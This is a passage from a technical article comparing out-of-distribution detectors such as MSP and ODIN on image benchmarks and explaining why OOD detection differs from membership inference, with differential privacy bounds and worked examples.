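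MSP did worse than chance on attacked images because the attack made the network very confident in the wrong class. The consistency score beat MSP in all 42 runs, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before the experiment, and feature displacement did better than both. These results apply to an attacker who ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about it can defeat the consistency score.

### Results for out-of-distribution inputs

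In the OOD columns, by contrast, label stability had an AUROC of 68.4% on SVHN and 72.5% on CIFAR-100. ID images tended to keep their labels more often than OOD images, so in that sense the premise was true on these networks. But MSP reached 89.0% and 85.3% without any perturbation, and the full consistency score was worse than MSP on both datasets. Before the experiments, Kalita and Singh correctly predicted that consistency would not beat MSP on near-OOD images, or the energy and Mahalanobis scores on far-OOD images.

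The one exception was the score from the noise operation alone, which beat MSP on SVHN in 39 of 42 runs, by 2.0 percentage points on average. Nobody had predicted this result, and the same score was slightly worse than MSP on CIFAR-100, so it needs confirmation on other far-OOD data before anyone relies on it.

The results also leave open whether combining consistency with MSP would improve OOD detection, because the test at equal margins compared correct predictions with errors. They don't rule out gains from ODIN or PRO either, whose steps follow the gradient. The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on its kind. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the images about half as much as the brightness increase did, measured by pixel distance. Yet on the convolutional networks with a new final layer, it changed the predicted label for 21.7% of images, compared with 2.8% for brightness.

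### A test at matched clean confidence

A developer can adapt the equal-margin test to find out whether a perturbation adds anything to OOD detection on a particular classifier.

1. Collect held-out ID images and OOD images of the kinds the system might encounter, including near-OOD ones. The ID images should not come from the training set, because training can move the boundary away from its own examples.
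2. Run each clean image through the network and compute the log-odds of the predicted class:
$$\ell(x) = f_{\hat y}(x) - \log\sum_{i\neq\hat y}e^{f_i(x)}$$
This quantity ranks images exactly as MSP does. It also avoids a rounding problem, since 32-bit software stores every probability with log-odds above about 17 as exactly 1.
3. Apply the perturbation that the detector would use, with the same ε for every image, and record how far the score moves. Testing a raising step, a lowering step and random noise separately will show whether the direction matters.
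4. Sort the images into narrow groups by clean log-odds, and leave out groups with few ID or few OOD images.
5. Within each group, compute the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the ID image moves less. This is an AUROC. Average it over the groups, giving more weight to groups with more pairs.

Suppose one group contains three ID images whose confidence falls by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, and three OOD images whose confidence falls by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09. The ID image's confidence falls less in seven of the nine ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC for the group is 78%.

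An average AUROC near 50% means the size of the shift does little to separate ID from OOD images once the clean confidence is known. A clearly higher value means ID images are harder to manipulate than equally confident OOD images, which favours a step that lowers confidence, such as PRO's. A clearly lower value means ID images respond more, which favours a step that raises confidence, such as ODIN's. If the AUROC is 85% without grouping and 51% with it, nearly all of the apparent robustness of ID images comes from their higher clean confidence.

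The groups need to be narrow because ID images may still have higher confidence than OOD images within a wide group, and the ceiling on probabilities would then produce a false difference. A simple check is to repeat the test with groups half as wide. Another is to measure the shift in log-odds as well as in probability. The results should be almost the same within a narrow group, where equal changes in log-odds produce nearly equal changes in probability.

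The developer should also confirm that any difference improves detection. One way is to fit two logistic regressions that predict whether an image is ID, one from its clean log-odds alone and one from the clean log-odds and the shift, and compare their AUROCs on held-out images. Resampling the images many times gives an interval for the improvement. The developer should run the test separately for each OOD dataset, because pooling could hide opposite effects like those on MNIST and CIFAR-100. If the preferred direction differs between datasets, a single perturbation step will help with some OOD inputs and hurt with others, so MSP or a feature-based score such as fDBD is a safer default.

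## Measuring how well a detector works

The test at matched confidence shows whether a perturbation adds information, but a developer also needs to know how many inputs the detector will get wrong. ODIN's published error rates vary widely with the network, the OOD data and how the researchers chose its settings.

### ODIN's original evaluation

Liang and colleagues trained two network designs, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100. The DenseNet misclassified 4.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 22.4% of the CIFAR-100 ones, while the Wide ResNet misclassified 3.7% and 19.9%. They then tested the four networks on seven OOD datasets, five of photographs and two of random noise. At 95% TPR, ODIN had a lower FPR than MSP in all 28 combinations of network and dataset. The table shows the results for two of the photograph datasets.

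| Network | TinyImageNet crops, MSP → ODIN | LSUN resized, MSP → ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.7% → 4.3% | 33.6% → 3.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.9% → 23.4% | 35.0% → 17.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.8% → 17.3% | 83.3% → 44.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% → 43.9% | 82.2% → 56.5% |

The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% is one of the best results on photographs. With the Wide ResNet, ODIN still accepted 23.4% of the same TinyImageNet crops, even though that network classifies CIFAR-10 more accurately than the DenseNet. Random noise was much easier for ODIN, which accepted at most 1% of it on any of the four networks, while MSP accepted up to 99%.

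The improvement also depends on the metric. With the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet and resized TinyImageNet images, ODIN cut the FPR from 45.6% to 25.5%, but the AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. The area under the precision-recall curve, with ID images as positives, fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. Most of the gain here was near the 95% threshold. Since Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each OOD dataset, all these figures are close to a best case.

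### What happens when the distributions are close

The near-OOD test that split CIFAR-100 into 80 ID classes (CIFAR-80) and 20 OOD classes (CIFAR-20) was much harder. Both groups of images come from the same collection and have the same size and style. ODIN reduced the DenseNet's FPR only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and the Wide ResNet's from 80.4% to 78.3%.

To find out how similarity affects detection, Liang and colleagues measured the distance between image sets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two images,

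$$k(v,w) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v-w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images whose pixels differ greatly. For two sets *V* and *W*, let $\bar k(V,W)$ be the average similarity between an image from *V* and one from *W*, and let $\bar k(V,V)$ and $\bar k(W,W)$ be the averages within each set. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2(V,W) = \bar k(V,V) + \bar k(W,W) - 2\,\bar k(V,W)$$

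The squared MMD is zero if images are no more similar within each set than between the sets. If the average similarity is 0.40 within each set and 0.30 between them, the squared MMD is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.20.

The table compares the distances with the FPRs of the CIFAR-80 DenseNet.

| OOD images | MMD from CIFAR-80 | FPR, MSP | FPR, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 67.1% | 20.9% |
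| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.120 | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| iSUN, resized | 0.116 | 86.1% | 50.2% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.095 | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 84.1% | 81.1% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that detection tends to get harder as the OOD images become more similar to the ID images. They suggest that crops are more distant from the ID images than resized photographs are, because a crop contains only local detail, whereas a resized photograph keeps its overall composition, as a CIFAR image does. The general trend makes sense, since there are fewer differences to detect as the distributions converge, and no detector could beat chance if they were identical.

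MSP follows the trend only partway, since its FPR on CIFAR-20 is about the same as on the three resized datasets. ODIN's advantage over MSP, however, shrinks from 38 percentage points on resized TinyImageNet to 3 on CIFAR-20. The small difference in MMD between those two datasets is unlikely to explain such a large drop. MMD compares pixels, so it may not capture differences in how the images were made, and CIFAR-20 is the only OOD dataset in the table from the same source as the ID images.

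An example from Liang and colleagues shows why such inputs are difficult. The DenseNet gave very similar outputs for an apple (a CIFAR-80 class) and a red pepper (from CIFAR-20). For both images, the second and third largest outputs were close to the largest. ODIN's temperature helps when ID images have more uneven logits than OOD images, but these two images differed little in that respect.

### Results on standardised benchmarks

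*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods under common rules. Detectors that need no retraining all run on the same ordinary classifiers. Each detector's settings are chosen on validation images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test data, and the same settings are used for every OOD dataset. The benchmark also excludes 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scene photographs that overlap with the CIFAR classes.

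The resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images from the ODIN paper contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, so a later evaluation left them out. Part of ODIN's original advantage may have come from detecting these artefacts. They cannot explain all of it, because its advantage was also large on the cropped images.

The table gives the AUROC of MSP, ODIN and TempScale, which divides the logits by a temperature but does not perturb the image. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results are averages over three training runs of an 18-layer ResNet. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The results for the full 1,000-class ImageNet come from a 50-layer ResNet.

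| ID data | Near-OOD: MSP | TempScale | ODIN | Far-OOD: MSP | TempScale | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 88.1% | 82.9% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 83.7% | 80.3% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 77.1% | 74.8% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.5% |

ODIN did worse than MSP on near-OOD images in all four benchmarks and better on far-OOD images in three. Its near-OOD AUROC was lower than MSP's by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, the smallest gap, and by 5.2 on CIFAR-10, the largest. On the full ImageNet, ODIN's far-OOD AUROC was 4.2 points higher than MSP's, but two methods that don't need a backward pass did about as well: the energy score had the same AUROC as ODIN, and using the largest logit as the score gave 89.6%.

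No method was best on every benchmark. ASH, which modifies the network's activations, had the highest far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, at 95.7%, but its AUROC on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 was only 75.3%, well below ODIN's. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are lower than far-OOD scores partly by definition, because Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the two groups according to how difficult they were for detectors.

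The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict the ODIN paper, which also tested a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images. In that test, ODIN reduced a DenseNet's FPR from 57.1% to 47.2% and raised its AUROC from 89.0% to 89.8%. ODIN made almost no difference when a CIFAR-100 network was tested on CIFAR-10 images. However, the two studies used different networks and tuned ODIN differently. The ODIN paper's grid includes MSP's settings, so tuning on a near-OOD dataset can select settings close to MSP's, as it did for CIFAR-20.

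Zhang and colleagues use one validation set for all the CIFAR tests, made from 20 held-out TinyImageNet classes. On the other TinyImageNet classes, ODIN's AUROC was about five points below MSP's. These images are similar to the validation images, so tuning should normally have avoided such a large loss if the search had included the settings that make ODIN equivalent to MSP. The search probably left those settings out, so ODIN's poor near-OOD results may reflect the choice of settings as well as the method.

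Chen and colleagues reported newer results on the same benchmark in 2025. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, ODIN's FPR was 77.0%, compared with 53.1% for MSP, while PRO improved on MSP. ODIN fell further behind on the robust classifier LRR, where its average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 78.8%, compared with 91.6% for MSP. MNIST was again the exception, with ODIN's AUROC about one point above MSP's, but ODIN's FPR was still worse, at 26.6% compared with 19.7%.

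There is less evidence about large pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures, but scored them only with MSP and the largest logit. DINOv2 with a trained final layer was better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design in every detection test. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD images but had no consistent advantage on near-OOD ones. These gains are weak evidence about ODIN, because detectors rank differently on different networks. ASH and another of the leading methods on the ResNet performed much worse on transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis detector performed much better on transformers than on the ResNet.

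Standard tests also leave out corrupted and restyled images of known classes, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, which are a common source of false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues included such images as in-distribution, MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most detectors lost more than ten points. A developer who measures error rates only on clean ID images could therefore greatly underestimate how often the detector will reject usable inputs.

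### Why raising scores can hurt near-OOD detection

According to Chen and colleagues, ODIN's step raises false confidence on near-OOD images but barely changes high ID confidence, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. This causes an error only when an OOD image overtakes an ID image that the classifier is less sure about. A clear photograph of a dog would still rank above a wolf that the classifier takes for a dog, but a blurred one might not. Suppose the blurred dog starts with a confidence of 0.80 and the wolf with 0.78. If the step raises them to 0.84 and 0.88, the wolf ranks higher. These less certain ID images also determine the threshold at 95% TPR.

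This explanation doesn't apply at ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000, where confidence is far below its ceiling. At that temperature, the perturbation step harms the ranking only if it raises the summed logit gaps of OOD images more than those of similarly scored ID images. This could happen with near-OOD images because they share many features with the training classes, and the step can strengthen those features. It is less likely with images that have few such features, which would fit ODIN's better results on far-OOD data.

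The TempScale results support part of this account. TempScale, which uses a temperature without a perturbation, did slightly better than MSP in all eight comparisons, while ODIN did worse than MSP on near-OOD images every time. But ODIN can use a much higher temperature than TempScale, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the temperature. Running ODIN at the same temperature with ε = 0 would separate them.

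### From error rates to alarms

Suppose a deployed system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 500 (5%) are OOD. With ID inputs as the positives, a TPR of 95% means that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,500 ID inputs, which gives 475 false alarms. At an FPR of 4.3%, it misses about 21 of the 500 OOD inputs, compared with 385 at an FPR of 77%. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases. The two FPRs come from different networks and OOD datasets, so the difference between them can't be attributed to any single change.

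The second calculation also depends on what the 77% means. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so in their benchmark a TPR of 95% means the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and the FPR is the share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects. Chen and colleagues follow that benchmark's protocol, and their AUROCs for MSP and ODIN average to the same values as in the table above, so their FPRs, including the 77% and those for PRO, very probably have the same meaning. In that case, the detector catches 475 of the 500 OOD inputs but raises 7,315 false alarms. MSP, with an FPR of 53.1%, would raise about 5,043. AUROC is the same whether OOD or ID inputs are the positives.

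| Rate | Positives | OOD inputs rejected | ID inputs rejected | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 4.3% | ID | 479 | 475 | 50% |
| ODIN, 77% | ID | 115 | 475 | 19% |
| ODIN, 77% (probable meaning) | OOD | 475 | 7,315 | 6% |

The last column follows from a general formula. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, *r* the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects, and *a* the share of ID inputs that it rejects, then

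$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}$$

If 5% of inputs were OOD, a detector that caught all of them but rejected 5% of ID inputs would be right in only 51% of its alarms. If only 0.5% were OOD, the detector with an FPR of 4.3% would be right in about 9% of its alarms. Setting the threshold for a higher TPR, such as 99%, would reduce false alarms to about a fifth, but the detector would miss more OOD inputs.

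The ODIN paper's summary measure, detection error, is the average of the two error rates, which assumes that half of all inputs are OOD. For the 4.3% result, the detection error is (5% + 4.3%)/2 ≈ 4.7%. In the deployment example, that detector makes about 496 errors (475 false alarms and 21 misses), while accepting every input would produce 500. The detector is still worth using if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it might in a vehicle that can hand control to a person, but it may be worse than no detector where false alarms cause serious problems.

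### Do these scores measure distribution?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner benchmarks cannot remove such errors, because a classifier trained only on ID classes is not trained to distinguish them from everything else. MSP measures only label uncertainty, while feature-based detectors such as the Mahalanobis detector measure how unfamiliar the network's features are. Either quantity can be high for an ID input and low for an OOD input. They criticise the ODIN paper, among others.

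The features a network learns for classification may not separate OOD inputs from its training classes. In one experiment, a network was trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and dogs were treated as OOD. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

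Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error is unavoidable for ImageNet classifiers. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on its features for both ID and OOD images, giving the linear classifier information that a real detector would lack. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD dataset, and they call the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC irreducible. But the oracle uses only a linear rule on the last layer of features, so its result does not show that the gap is irreducible for every detector. ODIN's gradient also depends on the earlier layers, so a perturbation can affect two images differently even if their final features are nearly the same. The oracle therefore sets no strict limit on ODIN, although ODIN's gradient still comes from a network that learned only to separate the known classes.

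Uncertainty scores have a different weakness, because a good classifier should also be unsure about some ID images, such as ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of uncertainty scores was only around 60%. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, scores such as MSP and energy also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

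A detector can be useful without measuring distribution directly, as long as its score correlates with whether an input is OOD. An MSP detector with an AUROC of 88% on near-OOD images is useful even if it measures label uncertainty. However, Li and colleagues' experiments show that the correlation depends on the kind of OOD input. On images of striped textures, for example, all the uncertainty scores they tested were close to chance. A good benchmark average therefore does not guarantee useful performance on a new kind of input.

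Li and colleagues accept that larger models help with the missing features, but find that progress on near-OOD images is very slow. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best actual detector did worse than the oracle. Much of that extra error came from features that were irrelevant to the OOD data. Selecting the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best selection for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

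Developers can also include examples of OOD inputs in training. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these inputs. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, it had a near-OOD AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 88.0% for MSP on an ordinary classifier. But Li and colleagues found that it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on images with shifts in style or quality by more than ten percentage points. If the system needs to classify such images correctly, and not only flag them, this loss of accuracy could outweigh the improvement in detection.

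A more direct solution is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups, but often failed to flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues therefore recommend this approach only when the developer can collect examples that represent the OOD inputs the system will receive.

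Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that the problem also affects models of the training distribution itself, which can estimate how probable an input is without class labels. ID values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values with mean 2 and variance 1. The detector models the ID data as a normal distribution with mean μ and rejects values that have a low probability under this model. The correct model, μ = 0, gives −3 and 3 the same score, although 3 is far more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is about 86%. Moving μ far below zero makes the model badly wrong about the ID data, but the detector then ranks larger values as more suspicious, and its AUROC rises to about 92%, the highest possible.

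The example shows that a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector, but the badly wrong model does better here only because the OOD values tend to be larger than the ID values. If the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, the badly wrong model's AUROC would fall to about 8%, while the correct model's would stay at 86%. The correct model is the safer choice for a developer who does not know which OOD inputs to expect.

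## Why a test of distribution does not identify training examples

The in-distribution images in ODIN's evaluation were all test images, so none were in the training set. A perfect OOD detector would accept all of them, and as a membership test it would be wrong about each one. At the 95% TPR that Liang and colleagues use, ODIN accepts 95% of these images, all of which would count as false positives in a membership experiment. ODIN's AUROC of 99.1% for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet against TinyImageNet crops is therefore no evidence about membership, since neither group of images contains a member.

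### Scores that do not depend on the training set

A better OOD detector would not solve this problem. The argument has four steps:

1. Every member is a random draw from the distribution *P*, and so is a fresh example.
2. Suppose somebody fixes a score without using the training set *D*. The score then depends only on the example, so it has the same distribution for members as for fresh examples.
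3. A random member is as likely to score below a random fresh example as above it, so the expected AUROC is 50%.
4. A membership test can beat chance only if its score depends on *D*, which normally means that it has to use the trained model.

Yeom and colleagues prove the central point with Bayes' rule. In their game, the example *z* has equal prior probabilities of being a member and of being fresh, so

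$$\Pr(\text{member}\mid z)=\frac{\tfrac12\Pr(z\mid\text{member})}{\Pr(z)}=\frac{\tfrac12\Pr(z\mid\text{fresh})}{\Pr(z)}=\Pr(\text{fresh}\mid z)$$

The middle step holds because picking a random entry from a randomly sampled training set gives *z* the same probability as sampling it directly from *P*.

Even the best possible OOD score has this limitation. If *p* and *q* are the probability densities of *P* and *Q*, no score separates the two distributions better than the ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Suppose 70% of pet photographs have a ratio above 20. Then, on average, 70% of the pet photographs in the training set and 70% of new ones have a ratio above 20. For any one training set, the AUROC for separating members from non-members can differ slightly from 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

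ODIN's score depends on *D* because it uses the network's weights, which were learned from *D*. Training on a photograph of a cat tends to raise the logit for "cat" on that photograph, so its ODIN score may be slightly higher than if it had been left out of training. A developer could measure this effect by computing ODIN scores for training images and test images and taking the AUROC between the two groups. The Mahalanobis detector depends on *D* through its class averages as well as the weights, because it computes those averages from the training images. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so including any one of them moves the class average by only 1/5,000 of that image's distance from the average of the others.

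### Different limits for the two tasks

An OOD detector accepts some set of images, *A*. With ID inputs as the positives, its TPR is the probability of *A* under *P*, and its FPR is the probability of *A* under *Q*. Hence

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=P(A)-Q(A)\le\max_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of images. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, this distance is 68%. If the OOD mean were 0.5 instead, the distance would be 20%, so no detector's TPR could exceed its FPR by more than 20 percentage points.

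The limit on membership inference depends on how much the trained model is affected by whether a particular example was in *D*, and *Q* has no effect on it. If leaving an example out made no difference to which models training might produce, an attacker could not detect its membership even with full access to the weights. Making the airplane photographs easier to recognise would not change this.

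Yeom and colleagues define membership advantage as an attack's TPR minus its FPR, with members as the positives. An advantage of 0% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The attack's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy when half the examples are members, is (1 + advantage)/2.

### Guessing membership from correct classification

The simplest membership attack labels an example a member if the classifier gets it right. Its TPR is the classifier's accuracy on the training set, and its FPR is the classifier's accuracy on new examples from *P*. The advantage is therefore the generalisation gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy. Yeom and colleagues prove a more general version for any loss bounded by a constant *B*. If the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the example's loss divided by *B*, the advantage is the average gap in loss divided by *B*.

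The CIFAR-10 DenseNet in ODIN's evaluation misclassified 4.81% of the test images. Assume that it classified every training image correctly. This is a plausible assumption, because a CIFAR-10 DenseNet trained by Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, reached 99.97%. The attack's TPR is then 100%, its FPR is 95.19% and its advantage is 4.81%, so

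$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{100\%+4.81\%}{2}\approx 52.4\%$$

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack labels all the members correctly but labels about 952 of the non-members as members, so only 51% of its "member" labels are right. All of its roughly 48 "non-member" labels are right, because under the assumption a misclassified image cannot have been in the training set. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, which misclassified 22.37% of its test images, the balanced accuracy would rise to 61.2%.

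The generalisation gap is useful because it also measures how much the model depends on individual examples. Yeom and colleagues cite a result that the average gap in loss equals the average increase in the loss on a training example when the model is retrained with a fresh example in its place.

The gap does not limit how well other attacks can do. A test based only on correct classification treats a member with a confidence of 0.999 the same as a non-member with a confidence of 0.93, but an attack that uses the confidence might separate them.

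### Leakage that the gap does not explain

Khalil and colleagues measured how well simple attacks on a model's outputs worked against CIFAR-10 DenseNets trained in different ways. Dropout disables random units during training, and regularisation penalises large weights. Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class. The gap in the table is the difference between the two accuracy figures.

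| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Attack's advantage | Attack's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.97% | 87.91% | 12.1 | 22.1% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.47% | 13.5 | 37.0% | 67.3% |
| Regularisation, 25% dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 8.1 | 15.4% | 56.0% |
| Regularisation, 50% dropout | 91.97% | 84.89% | 7.1 | 7.5% | 53.6% |
| Strong regularisation | 60.35% | 59.71% | 0.6 | 0.8% | 50.1% |

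On the first three networks, the advantage was roughly two to three times the gap. The advantage could also differ greatly between networks with similar gaps. Raising dropout from 25% to 50% reduced the gap by only one point but halved the advantage. Label smoothing widened the gap slightly and increased the advantage from 22.1% to 37.0%. Khalil and colleagues suggest that the smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's predictions on training examples. The advantages are slightly overstated because they use the best threshold for each network.

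In recent studies, the generalisation gap only partly predicts how vulnerable a model is to membership inference. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that most attacks become more accurate as the gap grows. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that two models with similar overfitting can differ in vulnerability. It describes the literature on generalisation as conflicting.

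Khalil and colleagues cite their network with 25% dropout as evidence that models can leak without overfitting. It is their most accurate network, but it still has a gap of eight points. In their tests on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, models with gaps of about two points had advantages of about 2%. These results are weaker evidence for leakage without overfitting, although a few members could be badly exposed even if the average advantage is small.

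Yeom and colleagues prove that someone who trains a model can deliberately make it leak membership severely without overfitting. For every training example, a malicious training program uses secret keys to generate several random-looking inputs with random-looking labels, and also trains the model on these. An attacker who has the keys can generate the same inputs for any candidate example and check whether the model returns the matching labels. With ten classes and five keys, a non-member passes by chance about once in 100,000 tries. Ordinary users would almost never submit these inputs, so the model's accuracy on normal data hardly changes. Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers this way and could recover membership with very little loss of accuracy. Honest developers don't do this, but the construction shows that a small gap between training and test performance cannot by itself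 guarantee privacy.

### Bounds from differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, because it limits how much any one example can affect the training result. Let *D* and *D′* be training sets that differ in one example, and let *R* be any set of models. A training procedure *M* is differentially private with parameters η and δ if

$$\Pr(M(D)\in R)\le e^{\eta}\,\Pr(M(D')\in R)+\delta$$

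Papers usually write the privacy parameter η as ε, which is also the symbol for perturbation size in ODIN. A smaller η gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual way to train a network privately is to limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise.

For an attacker, *R* can be the set of models that lead to the answer "member" for a given example. That answer can be at most $e^{\eta}$ times as likely when the example was in the training set as when it was not, apart from δ. The same applies in reverse to the answer "non-member". This gives two inequalities:

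$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\eta}\,\text{FPR}+\delta,\qquad 1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\eta}(1-\text{TPR})+\delta$$

Adding them and rearranging gives the bound that Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, prove:

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le\frac{e^{\eta}-1+2\delta}{e^{\eta}+1}$$

The bound of Humphries and colleagues improves on two earlier ones. Yeom and colleagues showed that the advantage is at most $e^{\eta}-1$ when δ = 0, which gives no information once η exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. *That which we call private* (2019) lowered the limit to $1-e^{-\eta}(1-\delta)$. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), an attack can reach the Humphries bound exactly in some cases, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) notes that such a bound can still be loose for a particular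 dataset, because differential privacy must hold for all possible datasets.

The table compares the limits for δ = 0. The last column follows from the first inequality.

| η | Advantage, Yeom and colleagues | Advantage, *That which we call private* | Advantage, Humphries and colleagues | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 39.3% | 24.5% | 0.16% |
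| 1 | No limit | 63.2% | 46.2% | 0.27% |
| 5 | No limit | 99.3% | 98.7% | 14.8% |

At η = 0.1, no attack can have a balanced accuracy above 52.5%, which is about what the crude attack achieves on ODIN's DenseNet. At η = 1, the limit on advantage is a fairly weak 46.2%, but an attacker who wrongly labels no more than 1 in 1,000 non-members as members can identify at most 2.7 in 1,000 members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) also derives a limit for each FPR and argues that membership advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage.

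Khalil and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 DenseNet with differential privacy at η = 4.95. In theory, that setting limits an attack's advantage to about 98.6%, but their attack reached only 0.5%. The network's test accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 87.9% for the ordinary one, and training took about twice as long. However, the strongly regularised network had almost the same accuracy and leaked almost as little, without any formal guarantee. The near-chance result may therefore be due less to the added noise than to how poorly both networks fitted their training data. A stronger attack might also have achieved a larger advantage.

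These bounds on membership inference assume that training examples are independent draws from *P*. Humphries and colleagues show that the bounds can fail when this assumption is false, for instance if all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from others.

### Four photographs

Whether membership inference is harder than OOD detection depends on the input. The table considers four photographs and the cat-and-dog classifier.

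| Photograph | From *P*? | In *D*? | OOD detection | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat from the training set | Yes | Yes | Easy | Hard |
| Clear cat taken today | Yes | No | Easy | Hard |
| Airplane | No | No | Easy if *Q* is far from *P* | Follows from the OOD answer |
| Cat behind a red net, from the training set | Yes | Yes | Hard | Often easier |

A *typical member* and a *typical non-member* are the hardest pair for a membership test. The classifier would recognise either photograph whether or not it had trained on it, because the training set contains thousands of other clear photographs of cats. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) argue in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that membership attacks may be better at separating typical examples from outliers or OOD examples than at identifying which typical examples were members. They cite findings that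 well-represented non-members produce more false positives, and that members get similar scores to non-members that closely resemble them. An attack might therefore show that the model trained on photographs of a certain kind without showing which ones.

Near-duplicates make this problem worse. Suppose someone takes two almost identical photographs of a cat a second apart, and only one ends up in the training set. The other is a non-member, but the classifier will treat the two in nearly the same way. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) discusses the same difficulty for language models, where a paraphrase of a training sentence may count as a non-member. Some researchers therefore count an example as a member if any training example lies within a distance *r* of it. Setting *r* = 0 gives the usual definition. With a larger *r*, more examples count as members, but membership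 then means only that the training set contains something similar. If *r* is so large that nearly every photograph from *P* counts as a member, the test becomes close to an OOD test.

The airplane, an *OOD non-member*, is the one case where an OOD detector can also determine membership. If every training example came from *P* and the airplane could not have, it was not in the training set. A membership attack that uses the model's confidence can still get this wrong, because the classifier may assign high confidence to the label "cat". An attack that checks whether the classifier is correct cannot be used, because neither label fits an airplane. Including many airplanes among the non-members would make a membership test seem better than it is, because an OOD detector could reject them without any information about which examples were in the training set.

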